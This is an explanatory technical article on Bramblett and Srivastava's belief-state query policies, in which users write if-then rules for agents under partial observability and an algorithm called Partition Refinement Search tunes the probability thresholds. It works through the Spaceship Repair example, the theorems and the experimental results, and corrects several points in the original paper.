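# Belief-state query policies: Daniel Bramblett and Siddharth Srivastava on user-aligned planning under partial observability

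## The planning problem and how a belief-state query policy is written

A belief-state query policy controls an agent that cannot observe everything it needs to know. It is a list of if-then rules whose conditions depend on how probable something is given the evidence so far, such as "if the robot is probably broken, repair it." In *Belief-State Query Policies for User-Aligned POMDPs*, Daniel Bramblett and Siddharth Srivastava, both at Arizona State University, proposed that a user should write the rules but leave the probability thresholds open, and that an algorithm should then choose the thresholds that bring the agent to its goal soonest. The paper appeared at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, in Vancouver in December 2024.

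The more common way to steer such an agent is to write a reward function, a formula that scores what happens, but even experts often get these wrong. A rule such as "if you are fairly sure the road is clear, go" is easier to write, but it doesn't give "fairly sure" a value.

### Acting on noisy evidence

Bramblett and Srivastava explain their framework with a small invented problem, Spaceship Repair. A robot on a spaceship has trouble communicating with the ship and must decide whether to try to repair itself or the ship. It has an unreliable error detector for each. In the version used for most of the paper's illustrations, the detectors are right 60% of the time about the robot and 75% of the time about the ship. Every repair risks causing new faults, and the user would rather take that risk with the robot than with the ship.

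The standard model for problems like this is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It has sets of possible world states, actions, and observations. A transition function T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. An observation function Ω(s′, a, o) gives the probability of observing o after action a leads to s′. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and "partially observable" means that the agent receives observations but can't see the state directly.

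In Spaceship Repair, a state records whether the robot is broken, whether the ship is broken, and where the robot is. The robot can repair itself, repair the ship, or wait. Choosing a repair sends it towards the repair station for that component. After each step, it gets one reading from each of the two detectors.

Since the agent does not know the state, it keeps a probability for every state it might be in. This distribution is its belief state, b. After each action a and observation o, the agent replaces b with a new belief state b′ by Bayes' rule:

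b′(s′) = α · Ω(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) · b(s)

The sum over all states s gives the probability, without the new observation, that the state is now s′. Ω weights that probability by how likely the observation would be in s′, and α rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the robot starts with a probability of one quarter on each of four cases: both broken, only the robot, only the ship, neither. It waits, and both detectors report an error. The robot's actions can't change what is broken, because the task ends on arrival at the right station and the repair is outside the model, so the sum leaves each probability at one quarter. The two readings are independent, so a double error has probability 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 if both are broken, 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 if only the robot is, 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30 if only the ship is, and 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10 if neither is. Because the starting probabilities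 were equal, these four numbers are also the new belief state. The probability that the robot is broken is 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60, and for the ship it is 0.45 + 0.30 = 0.75. A second error reading for the robot would raise the probability that it is broken to about 0.69, while a no-error reading would return it to 0.50.

The belief state contains everything in the past actions and observations that bears on the future, so a planner can use it and discard the history. Planning is still hard, because there are infinitely many belief states and the planner must find the best action for each. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) notes in its review of the field that exact solution is PSPACE-hard when the number of steps is limited, so no known method handles large cases efficiently, and undecidable when the number is unlimited, so no algorithm works in general. Practical solvers therefore compute approximate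 solutions.

Bramblett and Srivastava use a type of POMDP they call the goal-oriented POMDP (gPOMDP). It adds a set of goal states that the agent cannot leave, a horizon H (the maximum number of steps in an execution), and an initial belief state b₀. Each step has a cost of 1 outside a goal state and 0 inside one, so nobody has to design a reward. Success depends on the true state, regardless of what the agent believes. In Spaceship Repair, the robot succeeds by reaching the station of a broken component, however confident it was that the component was broken.

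States in a gPOMDP also have internal structure. The modeller lists objects (here the robot and the ship) and functions over them (here whether an object is broken, and the robot's location), and a state is one complete assignment of values to those functions. The user's rules can then refer to these same objects and functions.

### Queries, rules and thresholds

A belief-state query (BSQ) is a yes-or-no test on the belief state. Most queries compare a probability with a threshold:

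Pr[φ] ∘ Θ

Here φ is a statement in first-order logic about the state, Pr[φ] is its probability under the current belief state, ∘ is a comparison such as > or ≤, and Θ is a number the user leaves unspecified. "A high likelihood that the robot is broken" becomes Pr[robot broken] > Θ.

A query can also compare a fully observable quantity with a threshold. If the robot could see its own location, the user might write Pr[location < Θ] = 1. Because the agent sees the quantity, the statement in brackets is certainly true or certainly false, and Θ now stands for a position or a distance. In one of the paper's test problems, a rover scans a rock once it is within a distance Θ₃ of it, so the algorithm has to find a good distance as well as good probabilities. A threshold can only be one side of a comparison, so a user cannot leave the algorithm to choose *which* rock to scan.

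A compound BSQ joins queries with "and" or "or", for instance "the robot is probably broken and its location is below a given value". The formal definition allows a compound to be either a conjunction or a disjunction, but some of the paper's rule lists mix the two once all their conditions are spelled out, so the definition is best read as allowing both in one compound.

A parameterized BSQ policy is a list of rules, each of which pairs a compound BSQ with one action. The list for Spaceship Repair has two thresholds:

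- If Pr[robot broken] > Θ₁, repair the robot.
- Else if Pr[ship broken] > Θ₂, repair the ship.
- Else wait.

Replace Θ₁ and Θ₂ with actual numbers and the result is a BSQ policy, which the robot can execute as it stands.

Bramblett and Srivastava require the rules' conditions to be mutually exclusive and exhaustive, so that exactly one rule applies in every belief state, whatever threshold values the algorithm chooses. If two conditions held at once, the robot would have no instruction for choosing between their actions, and if none held, it would have no action to take. Writing the rules with "else if" and "else" meets this requirement automatically. For example, "else if Pr[ship broken] > Θ₂" is short for "Pr[robot broken] ≤ Θ₁ and Pr[ship broken] > Θ₂". Each condition applies only when all the conditions above it are false, so no two can hold together, and the final "else" covers every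 remaining case.

The order of the rules also expresses the user's preference. In the worked example, the belief state gives a probability of 0.60 for the robot and 0.75 for the ship. If Θ₁ is 0.55 and Θ₂ is 0.70, both probabilities are above their thresholds. The robot goes to repair itself because that rule comes first, even though the ship is more likely to be broken.

A second run uses the same rules and keeps Θ₂ at 0.70, but raises Θ₁ to 0.65. Both probabilities start at 0.50, so the robot waits. Both detectors then report errors, which raises the probability to 0.60 for the robot and 0.75 for the ship, and the robot sets off for the ship's station. The next readings are an error for the robot and an all-clear for the ship. The robot's probability rises to 0.69, the ship's drops to 0.50, and the robot turns back towards its own station. With five steps to either station and a horizon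 of 12, as in the paper's illustration, the robot has time for few such reversals.

The user fixes the statements inside the queries, the direction of each comparison, the order of the rules and the action attached to each rule. The algorithm sets only the thresholds. Somebody also has to supply the gPOMDP, including the accuracy of the detectors and the effects of each action, because the agent needs these to update its belief state.

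### What a longer rule list can express

Three rules are few, and the notation can carry a good deal more. In another of the paper's test problems, Store Visit, a robot moves about a city laid out as a grid. It must visit a bank and then a store. Some locations are unsafe, because of construction or traffic, and can put the robot out of action for good. At first it does not know where it is, though it can scan its surroundings to find out roughly. The rule list in the paper's appendix has three thresholds, and in words it runs as follows:

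1. If there is no location where the robot is at with probability at least Θ₃, scan.
2. Otherwise, if the probability that the robot has already been to a bank and is now at a store is at least Θ₁, visit the building.
3. Otherwise, take the stores one by one. If the probability that the robot has been to a bank, that this store lies to the right, and that the next location to the right is safe is at least Θ₂, move right. Test left, down and up in the same way.
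4. Otherwise, if the probability that the robot has not yet been to a bank and is now at one is at least Θ₁, visit the building.
5. Otherwise, take the banks one by one and test the four directions as for the stores, again with Θ₂.
6. Otherwise, scan.

"One by one" abbreviates a longer list, which has four movement rules for every store and every bank, plus the four other rules. A city with three stores and two banks therefore needs 24 rules. The list still has only three thresholds, because Θ₁ applies to visits to both kinds of building and Θ₂ applies to every move. The user can state a condition about "some store" or "every location" without naming each one, and can require two things in sequence.

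The movement rules combine the direction of the building and the safety of the next location in a single probability, so one threshold covers both. A user who wanted to be surer of safety than of direction would have to write two queries, each with its own threshold, and join them with "and".

The notation cannot express some preferences. Each belief state leads to exactly one action, so a user cannot write "in this situation either of these is fine, take whichever is quicker", a restriction Bramblett and Srivastava say they would like to relax. A user also cannot write "repair whichever is more likely to be broken", because every query compares one probability with one number, not with another probability.

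The rules also have no memory beyond the belief state. In Spaceship Repair, the user might want to add "once you have set off for a station, keep going" to prevent the reversal described above, but the belief state doesn't record which way the robot set off or why. In Store Visit, the rules can put the bank before the store only because the modeller included "has visited a bank" in the state. Likewise, the sensible action may be different with two steps left before the horizon than with ten, but the policy will do the same in both cases unless the modeller adds a step counter to the state. Bramblett and Srivastava suggest extending the approach to controllers with finite memory, and expect their theoretical results to carry over.

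### The quantity to minimise

The best thresholds are those that give the BSQ policy the lowest expected cost. Bramblett and Srivastava describe this cost as the expected time to reach a goal, and give its formula as the sum of t · pₜ(ϑ) for t from 1 to H. Here ϑ is a complete setting of the thresholds, and pₜ(ϑ) is the probability that the resulting policy first reaches a goal state at step t.

That formula leaves out runs that never reach the goal, so failure adds nothing to the expected cost, and minimising the printed formula would favour policies that almost never succeed. For example, a policy that reached the goal at step 5 in one run out of a hundred and failed in the other ninety-nine would have an expected cost of 0.05, while a policy that always arrived at step 6 would have an expected cost of 6.

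The experiments evidently use a different quantity from the printed formula. In describing them, Bramblett and Srivastava remark that the highest possible expected cost equals the horizon, H, which makes sense only if a failed run costs H. In the Spaceship Repair experiment, with a horizon of 12, the policy found by one version of their algorithm reached the goal in 49.8% of runs, and they report its expected cost as 8.52. Under the printed formula, the cost could not exceed 0.498 × 12, or about 6. If each failure costs 12 steps and each success costs 5, the distance to the nearer station, the expected cost is 0.498 × 5 + 0.502 × 12 ≈ 8.51, almost exactly the reported figure.

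The corrected formula is therefore

E(ϑ; H) = Σₜ t · pₜ(ϑ) + H · (1 − Σₜ pₜ(ϑ)), with t running from 1 to H.

The added term assigns a cost of H, the full horizon, to every run that fails. The same formula follows from the definition of the gPOMDP, since an agent that spends all H steps outside the goal incurs a cost of 1 at each step. "Expected cost" has this meaning from here on.

The optimisation problem is then to find

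ϑ⋆ = argmin E(ϑ; H), over all ϑ for which the policy has some chance of reaching the goal within H − 1 steps.

The side condition is weak. It excludes only policies that have no chance of reaching the goal before the last step, H, and a run that arrives exactly at step H has the same cost as a failure. The thresholds can be any real numbers, so there are infinitely many settings, but they produce only finitely many different behaviours.

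### Earlier work at Berkeley

Srivastava had used belief-state queries about a decade before the 2024 paper, in work with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others at the University of California, Berkeley, where Srivastava was a postdoctoral researcher, according to Coursera's profile. *First-Order Models for POMDPs*, a 2012 workshop paper by Srivastava, Russell and Avi Pfeffer, is about describing POMDPs in first-order logic. The source Bramblett and Srivastava cite for belief-state queries is a Berkeley technical report by Srivastava, Xiang Cheng, Russell and Pfeffer, which the 2024 paper dates to 2012. The method in that report drew the thresholds uniformly at random.

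*First-Order Open-Universe POMDPs* (Srivastava, Russell and colleagues, 2014), a conference paper from the same line of work, followed two years later. It deals with problems in which the agent does not know what objects exist, such as seeing a new object and picking it up. The abstract describes a different solution method, a variant of point-based value iteration, which computes values for a selected set of belief states, and does not mention belief-state queries.

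Choosing thresholds at random can turn up a good setting, but it doesn't show how many settings are worth trying or whether a better one lies between two already tried. According to Bramblett and Srivastava, nobody had analysed how the cost of such a policy depends on its thresholds, or had an algorithm that provably converges on the best ones.

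## Why only finitely many threshold settings matter

Drawing thresholds at random is feasible only because most settings produce the same behaviour as nearby settings. Take the rule "if Pr[robot broken] > Θ₁, repair the robot", and suppose Pr[robot broken] can only be 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6. Raising Θ₁ from 0.51 to 0.59 changes nothing, because the probability never falls between those two numbers. The behaviour can change only when Θ₁ crosses 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6.

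The same reasoning works for any rule list. Within H steps, an agent with finitely many actions and observations has only finitely many possible histories. Each history leads to one belief state, and each belief state gives one value for the probability in a query. The agent's behaviour can therefore change at only finitely many values of each threshold. Between two neighbouring values, every query has the same answer in every belief state the agent can reach, so the agent acts the same way and has the same expected cost. This makes expected cost a piecewise constant function of the thresholds, so we can find the best setting by trying one from each constant piece.

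Bramblett and Srivastava prove this in three theorems. Their proof is longer than the argument above, but it also shows how to compute where each terrace begins and ends.

### The strategy tree

The proof starts from a strategy tree, which contains every sequence of rules and observations that could occur within the horizon H. The root is the initial belief state. It has one branch for each rule, and each of these splits into one branch for each observation that could follow the rule's action. Each observation leads to a new belief state, where the tree branches by rule again. After H rounds, each path ends in a leaf, which represents one complete sequence of rules and observations.

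Spaceship Repair has three rules and four possible pairs of detector readings, so each round multiplies the number of leaves by 12. There are 144 leaves at a horizon of 2 and about 9 trillion at a horizon of 12.

The tree includes every rule at every belief state, even rules that no threshold setting would select there. Once the thresholds have values, only one rule applies at each belief state, but any of the possible observations can still follow. The braid of a threshold setting ϑ is the set of leaves reachable under that setting.

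Lemma 1 links leaves to thresholds. The belief state at any point in the tree is known, so Pr[φ] is just a number p there, and the query Pr[φ] ∘ Θ becomes the inequality p ∘ Θ, with Θ as the only unknown. If a condition joins queries with "and", all their inequalities must hold, and if it joins them with "or", one is enough. Each condition Ψ therefore has a definite set of settings, I(Ψ), that make it true at that point. To reach a leaf ℓ, a setting must satisfy every condition on the way:

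I(ℓ) = I(Ψ₁) ∩ I(Ψ₂) ∩ … ∩ I(Ψ_H)

Ψ₁ to Ψ_H are the conditions of the rules on the path to ℓ, each evaluated at the belief state where the agent applies the rule.

### Spaceship Repair with two steps

Both probabilities start at 0.5. With the same 60% and 75% detectors as before, one pair of readings moves the robot's to 0.4 or 0.6 and the ship's to 0.25 or 0.75. The robot makes only two decisions at a horizon of 2, so no other values matter. The three values for each probability divide its threshold's range into four intervals, so the possible settings form 4 × 4 = 16 cells.

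Some of these cells behave identically. If Θ₁ is below 0.4, the robot heads for its own station at both steps and never reaches the second rule, so Θ₂ has no effect and four cells merge into one. If Θ₁ is between 0.4 and 0.5, the robot still begins with its own repair, so the cut at Θ₂ = 0.5 has no effect either. Counting the distinct behaviours gives 12 regions:

| Θ₁ | Values of Θ₂ where behaviour changes | Regions |
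|---|---|---|
| below 0.4 | none | 1 |
| from 0.4 to below 0.5 | 0.25, 0.75 | 3 |
| from 0.5 to below 0.6 | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 | 4 |
| 0.6 or above | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 | 4 |

The total of 12 is calculated from the rule list. These regions differ in behaviour but not in cost, because both stations are five steps away and every run fails within two steps, at a cost of 2. At longer horizons, some regions differ in cost, though two can still happen to have the same cost.

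Many leaves of the tree belong to no region, because the inequalities on their paths contradict each other. Suppose the robot starts towards its own station, gets an error reading about itself, and then turns towards the ship's station. The first choice requires Θ₁ < 0.5. The second requires the robot's rule to fail at a probability of 0.6, so Θ₁ ≥ 0.6. No number meets both conditions, because a 50% chance of a fault can't be high enough to act on if a 60% chance is not. Bramblett and Srivastava use essentially this example and describe such leaves as not aligned with the user's requirements.

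There are 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 combinations of a first rule, a pair of readings and a second rule. By direct count, 24 of them are possible under some setting, eight for each first rule. The final pair of readings multiplies both numbers by four, so 96 of the 144 leaves are possible. Bramblett and Srivastava likewise report that a third of the leaves are impossible at this horizon, and that the share is larger at longer horizons.

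### Why the regions cannot overlap

With the earlier settings, Θ₁ = 0.55 and Θ₂ = 0.70, the robot waits at first. If its own detector then reports an error, it heads for its own station. If only the ship's detector reports one, it heads for the ship's station, and if neither does, it waits again. The braid has 16 leaves because each of the two rounds has one applicable rule and four possible pairs of readings. Combining the inequalities for all 16 leaves gives one of the 12 regions, 0.5 ≤ Θ₁ < 0.6 and 0.5 ≤ Θ₂ < 0.75.

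Raising Θ₁ to 0.65 sends the robot to the ship's station after two error readings, as in the earlier run, and makes it wait after an error reading for the robot alone. Nothing else changes. The new braid keeps eight of the old one's sixteen leaves and replaces the other eight.

Lemma 2 generalises this: no braid is a proper subset of another, so a braid that loses leaves must also gain some. To prove it, suppose that braid A were a proper subset of braid B. Pick a leaf that is in B but not in A, and compare it with the leaf in A whose path follows it for longest. The two paths must separate somewhere, and there are two possibilities:

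- They separate at a choice of rule. Both leaves are in B, so two different rules would apply in the same belief state under the same setting. The rules are mutually exclusive, so this can't happen.
- They separate at an observation. Up to that point the belief state and the action are the same, so both observations are possible under A's setting too. A must then contain a leaf that follows the chosen leaf for at least one observation longer, which contradicts the choice of the longest match.

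Any setting that satisfies all the inequalities of a braid L can reach every leaf in L, so its braid contains L. By Lemma 2, its braid contains no other leaves. The settings with braid L are therefore exactly the solutions of L's inequalities.

Theorem 1 shows that having the same braid is an equivalence relation, so the threshold settings divide into groups that don't overlap. Theorem 2 shows that each group is the set of solutions to its braid's inequalities, and Theorem 3 shows that the expected cost is constant within each group. The thresholds determine which leaves are reachable, but the probability of each leaf, and of having reached the goal along the way, depends only on the rules followed and the gPOMDP. A finite tree has finitely many leaves and therefore finitely many possible braids, so there are finitely many groups.

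Theorem 3 doesn't depend on the details of the cost formula, so it holds for both the one printed in the paper and the corrected one, which assigns a cost of H to a failed run. The proportion of runs that reach the goal is also constant within a region.

### Counting readings instead of probabilities

In Spaceship Repair, the edges of the regions have a simple formula, because the starting chances are even and the readings are independent evidence about faults that never change. Suppose one component has had j "broken" readings and k "not broken" readings, from a detector with accuracy p. The probability of these readings is proportional to pʲ(1 − p)ᵏ if the component is broken and to (1 − p)ʲpᵏ if it isn't. Bayes' rule and some cancelling give

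Pr[broken] = pᵈ / (pᵈ + (1 − p)ᵈ), where d = j − k.

Only the lead of one kind of reading over the other matters, not their order or total number. The formula gives these values:

| d | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot (p = 0.6) | 0.165 | 0.229 | 0.308 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.692 | 0.771 | 0.835 |
| Ship (p = 0.75) | 0.012 | 0.036 | 0.100 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.900 | 0.964 | 0.988 |

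A threshold between two neighbouring values in the table is really an instruction about a whole number. Any Θ₁ from 0.600 to just below 0.692 means "repair the robot once error readings lead by at least two". (The appendix has "greater than" where its own inequalities give "at least".)

At a horizon of H, the robot makes its last decision after H − 1 readings, so d can take 2H − 1 values. These values divide each threshold's range into 2H intervals, so the two thresholds together have at most 4H² regions. That is 16 regions at a horizon of 2, before merging, and 576 at a horizon of 12.

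### The cost is not convex

A convex function is shaped like a single bowl, and going downhill from any point leads to its lowest value. It has no jumps, except possibly at the edge of its domain, so a terraced cost function can't be convex unless it is flat. Almost any problem in which the thresholds affect the cost is therefore non-convex.

Bramblett and Srivastava also show that the cost can have several separate local minima. They estimated the cost of Spaceship Repair at 251,001 evenly spaced threshold settings, using 300 runs at each, with a horizon of 12 and both stations five steps away. They report two local minima, one at Θ₁ ≤ 0.16 and the other at Θ₁ ≥ 0.83 with Θ₂ ≤ 0.1. They attribute this to the short horizon, which makes it best for the robot to pick a station and go there regardless of the detector readings.

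The two values of Θ₁ follow from the formula. A five-step walk involves five decisions, and the robot makes the last one after four readings. Even if all four show no error in the robot, its probability of being broken is still 0.165, so with any lower Θ₁ it keeps walking to its own station. After four readings that do show an error, the probability is 0.835, so the robot walks to the ship's station regardless of its readings only if Θ₁ is at least that high. Either walk succeeds half the time. If the stations are on opposite sides of the starting point, the robot has no time to try the other one, and both strategies have an expected cost of 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 12 = 8.5.

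The edge at Θ₂ = 0.1 is the ship's value for d = −2, but the robot's behavior starts to change at a lower threshold. The robot ignores the ship's detector completely only if Θ₂ is below 0.012. Between 0.012 and 0.1, it sometimes stops to wait on the way, but only if the first three readings for the ship are all-clears, which happens in one run in 64 when the ship is broken. By calculation, the waiting adds at most about 0.02 steps to the average cost, which is too little to detect in an average over 300 runs, where the uncertainty is about 0.2. Once Θ₂ reaches 0.1, a lead of two all-clears is enough to stop the robot, and about one run in 12 with a broken ship includes a wait. The reported edge is probably where the waiting became common enough to show in the results.

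There are at most 576 different behaviours, and the grid of 251,001 settings misses some of them. Near 0 and 1, the ship's cut-off values are so close together that 10 of the 24 intervals for Θ₂ contain no grid point. A finer grid would mostly repeat behaviours already tested.

### The regions are not always convex either

Bramblett and Srivastava describe the regions as convex, meaning that a straight line between two settings in the same region never leaves it. This is true in Spaceship Repair, where every region is a rectangle, possibly unbounded in some directions, but it isn't true of every rule list their definitions allow.

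Suppose a car has two rules, "if Pr[road clear] > Θ₁ and Pr[brakes working] > Θ₂, go" and "else wait". Both probabilities are 0.5, and the horizon is one step. The car goes if both thresholds are below 0.5 and waits otherwise. The settings that make it wait form an L-shape. The settings (0.1, 0.7) and (0.7, 0.1) both make it wait, but their midpoint, (0.4, 0.4), makes it go.

A region can consist of separate pieces. Suppose a rule applies if Pr[A] > Θ or Pr[B] < Θ, where Pr[A] is 0.3 and Pr[B] is 0.7. The rule then applies only when Θ is below 0.3 or above 0.7.

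The mistake is in the description of the regions and doesn't affect the main result. The proofs of Lemma 2 and Theorem 3 don't use convexity, so the cost is still constant on each of finitely many regions. Each inequality compares one threshold with one number, so every region is a finite collection of boxes, and the L-shape is two boxes joined together. The rule lists in the paper's four test problems produce only regions that are single boxes.

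### Where finiteness runs out

The result requires a finite horizon. Without one, d in Spaceship Repair could be any whole number, so there would be infinitely many cut-off values, getting ever closer to 0 and 1.

This finiteness also depends on having a finite set of observations. Suppose a sensor could return any real number, and the resulting probability of a fault were equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The rule "if Pr[fault] > Θ, repair" would then apply with probability 1 − Θ. Any change in Θ, however small, would change the behaviour, so infinitely many settings would matter.

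A finite number of regions can still be enormous. Bramblett and Srivastava note that the number of policies with different expected costs grows exponentially with the horizon. Spaceship Repair has a limit of only 4H² regions because the order of the readings doesn't matter. In Store Visit the order does matter, because the robot moves between scans, and different histories can lead to different belief states. The number of cut-off values can therefore grow as fast as the number of histories, and each additional threshold multiplies the number of possible regions. At the horizon of 100 used for Store Visit, no computer could list every leaf of the tree.

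## Searching for the best thresholds and what the experiments found

Listing every leaf is infeasible at long horizons, so Bramblett and Srivastava find the regions by simulating the agent. Their algorithm, Partition Refinement Search (PRS), starts with all possible threshold settings in one piece and divides it as simulated runs reveal differences in behaviour. A piece may contain one region or many. PRS records the run costs for each piece and averages them to estimate the piece's cost.

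One round of the search has six steps:

1. Select a piece.
2. Draw a threshold setting from it, uniformly at random.
3. Simulate the resulting policy once, up to the horizon. The run has a cost and ends at some leaf ℓ of the strategy tree.
4. Compute I(ℓ), the set of all settings that can reach that leaf, and split the piece into the settings inside I(ℓ) and those outside it.
5. Give both new pieces the old piece's list of costs, and add the new cost to the inside piece only.
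6. Make the piece with the lowest average cost the current best.

If every setting in the piece can reach ℓ, the whole piece lies inside I(ℓ) and PRS does not split it. PRS repeats this process until its time runs out, then returns the current best piece.

In Spaceship Repair with a horizon of 2 and the 60% and 75% detectors, PRS might first draw Θ₁ = 0.55 and Θ₂ = 0.70. The robot waits, both detectors report errors, and the robot heads for its own station. It waits at even odds only if both thresholds are at least 0.5, and it chooses its own repair at a probability of 0.60 only if Θ₁ < 0.6. PRS therefore isolates the rectangle 0.5 ≤ Θ₁ < 0.6, Θ₂ ≥ 0.5.

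Suppose PRS selects this rectangle next and draws Θ₁ = 0.52 and Θ₂ = 0.80. The robot waits, only the ship's detector reports an error, and the robot waits again because 0.75 is below 0.80. That leaf requires Θ₂ ≥ 0.75, so PRS cuts the rectangle there. After two runs, both halves are complete regions, two of the 12 in this problem. Later runs may start from either half but will never split it.

The inherited costs are a slightly skewed sample. A run that both pieces could have produced counts for both, but the run that caused the split counts only for the inside piece. The outside piece therefore starts with too many shared outcomes and none that only it could produce, and only new runs correct this.

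Bramblett and Srivastava added some protection against bad early estimates. PRS starts by drawing 20 random settings and running each 40 times. Later, when a piece looks better than the current best, PRS brings its total to 40 runs before making it the new best. Forty runs still give only a rough estimate. In the Spaceship Repair experiment, a run under the best policy takes either 5 or 12 steps with about equal probability, so an average over 40 runs has a standard error of about 0.55 steps, which is larger than the differences between the better solvers on this problem.

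### Choosing which piece to try next

Step 1 involves a familiar trade-off. Runs spent on the cheapest piece so far sharpen its estimate, and runs spent elsewhere may turn up something cheaper. Bramblett and Srivastava concentrate on three selection rules, two of which use an exploration rate eᵣ that shrinks during the search:

- Epsilon-greedy (PRS-Epsilon) picks a random piece with probability eᵣ and otherwise the piece with the lowest estimated cost.
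- Boltzmann exploration (PRS-Bolt) picks at random, with probabilities that depend on estimated cost.
- Local Thompson sampling (PRS-Local) draws a random number for each piece from a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of that piece's costs, and picks the piece with the lowest number.

The printed formula for the Boltzmann rule is missing a minus sign. It makes the probability of selecting a piece proportional to exp(Ê/eᵣ), where Ê is the estimated cost, but minimising cost requires exp(−Ê/eᵣ). As printed, with eᵣ = 1, PRS would choose a piece with a cost of 12 about 20 times as often as one with a cost of 9. The first version of the paper, from May 2024, has the same error. PRS-Bolt did well in the experiments, so the code presumably has the right sign.

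### What Theorem 4 guarantees

By Theorem 4, the probability that PRS returns the optimal region approaches 1 as the number of runs goes to infinity. The proof has three parts.

First, PRS eventually samples every reachable leaf. In any round, the chance of sampling a particular reachable leaf is the product of three probabilities: that PRS selects a piece containing settings that can reach the leaf, that it randomly draws one of those settings, and that the simulation produces the observations that lead to the leaf. All three are above zero, and the tree has finitely many leaves.

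Second, once PRS has sampled every leaf that a piece can reach, that piece is exactly one region. By then PRS has split off any setting that cannot reach all of those leaves, so the remaining settings share a braid.

Third, PRS keeps returning to every piece, so by the law of large numbers each piece's average cost approaches its true cost. The skew from inherited costs disappears in the same way.

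The first part needs a slightly stronger assumption than Bramblett and Srivastava make. They require only that every piece always has a non-zero chance of selection, but if that chance shrinks too fast, the search may never visit a piece. The exploration rate eᵣ therefore has to fall slowly. If it started at 1 and halved every round, epsilon-greedy would make only two random selections on average in an infinite search. Their definition of a query also allows "=" as the comparison. A rule that applies only when a probability exactly equals Θ can create single-point regions, which a uniform draw has no chance of hitting. None of the four test problems has such a rule.

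The theorem gives no rate of convergence and no bound on the error when the search stops. Its proof relies on sampling every reachable leaf, which no search could do in the time the experiments allowed. Bramblett and Srivastava say the worst-case time and memory are proportional to the number of leaves. They expect the search to need much less in practice, because the user's rules make many leaves impossible and the early decisions in a run seem to determine most of the boundaries.

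A search that stops early may also return a piece that still contains several regions. The piece's estimated cost is then an average over several different policies, and someone has to pick one setting from it. The agent will follow the user's rule list whichever setting they pick, but the cost of that setting is uncertain, and evidence about it has to come from experiments.

### The four test problems

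Bramblett and Srivastava tested PRS on four problems, with two thresholds in the first two and three in the others.

**Lane Merger.** A car must change lanes before its own lane ends. Another car is in the other lane, at an unknown position and speed, and a noisy sensor reports whether a vehicle is in certain nearby areas. The car merges if the probability of a safe gap exceeds Θ₁. Otherwise, it slows down if it is still moving and the probability that the other car is within one position of it exceeds Θ₂. Otherwise, it keeps its speed. The model also includes an action for speeding up, but no rule uses it.

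**Spaceship Repair** uses the same rules as the illustrations but different numbers. The robot starts seven steps from its own station and five from the ship's. Its detectors are right 75% of the time about the robot and 55% of the time about the ship. In a quarter of all runs, neither component is broken and the goal is unreachable, so no policy can succeed more than 75% of the time.

**Graph Rock Sample** is a variant of RockSample, a standard test for POMDP planners. A rover moves between waypoints, some of which have rocks, and must bring back one sample of each rock type that has a safe rock. Sampling an unsafe rock permanently breaks the rover. The rules go through the rocks in a fixed order. If a rock of a type still needed is safe with probability at least Θ₁, the rover goes to it and takes a sample. If the probability is lower but at least Θ₂, the rover moves to within a distance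 Θ₃ of the rock and scans it. If no rock of a needed type meets either threshold, the rover heads for the drop-off point.

**Store Visit.** The problem and the rule list are the ones described earlier.

The horizon was 12 for Spaceship Repair and 100 for the other problems. PRS had 30 seconds for Spaceship Repair, 120 for Lane Merger and Graph Rock Sample, and 300 for Store Visit. It ran on a desktop-class processor without a graphics card. Bramblett and Srivastava ran each solver ten times per problem, then tested every solution in 25,000 fresh runs.

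### PRS against other ways of setting the thresholds

They compared PRS with three alternatives that use the same rule lists. The simplest draws thresholds at random, as in the earlier Berkeley work. The other two are general-purpose optimisers that don't use regions. Nelder-Mead keeps one more setting than there are thresholds and repeatedly replaces the worst. Particle Swarm moves ten settings around the threshold space, drawing them towards the best ones found so far. Both optimisers estimate the cost of a setting from 1,000 runs.

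The table gives the average expected cost, its standard deviation over the ten runs, and the share of runs that reached the goal.

| Method | Lane Merger | Spaceship Repair | Graph Rock Sample | Store Visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRS-Bolt | 4.39 ± 0.04; 99.6% | 8.52 ± 0.00; 49.8% | 18.19 ± 0.82; 96.0% | 19.81 ± 2.09; 95.6% |
| Nelder-Mead | 4.89 ± 0.65; 98.9% | 8.82 ± 0.38; 52.7% | 19.56 ± 1.44; 94.0% | 22.39 ± 8.24; 92.4% |
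| Particle Swarm | 4.91 ± 0.56; 99.0% | 8.69 ± 0.33; 52.0% | 21.12 ± 2.34; 91.3% | 18.95 ± 2.42; 96.6% |
| Random thresholds | 22.10 ± 15.70; 86.9% | 9.97 ± 0.77; 48.1% | 60.91 ± 18.46; 41.3% | 56.64 ± 33.04; 49.8% |

Choosing the thresholds well clearly matters. The average cost with random thresholds was 5.0 times that with PRS-Bolt's on Lane Merger, 3.3 times on Graph Rock Sample and 2.9 times on Store Visit. Bramblett and Srivastava write that the cost was more than triple on all three, which is slightly too high for Store Visit. The Store Visit ratio is imprecise, though, because costs varied so much across the ten random settings that their average has a standard error of about 10 steps.

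On Graph Rock Sample, part of the gap comes from the rules. If Θ₂ is at least as high as Θ₁, any rock that qualifies for a scan already qualifies for sampling, so the rover never scans anything. If both thresholds are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, this happens half the time.

The random baseline measures how much the choice of thresholds matters, but it is a weak test of PRS as a search method because it averages over ten random settings. A random search would try many settings and keep the best. Nelder-Mead is closer to a random search because it begins by testing 100 random settings.

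PRS-Bolt's lead over the two optimisers is much smaller. On three problems, its average cost is 2% to 10% below the better optimiser's. On Store Visit, Particle Swarm has the lower average, 18.95 against 19.81, though a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. Bramblett and Srivastava's statement that PRS always found the lowest-cost policy is therefore too strong. PRS is more clearly ahead on consistency. On Lane Merger and Spaceship Repair, its ten runs ended at almost identical costs, while the optimisers sometimes got stuck at worse settings.

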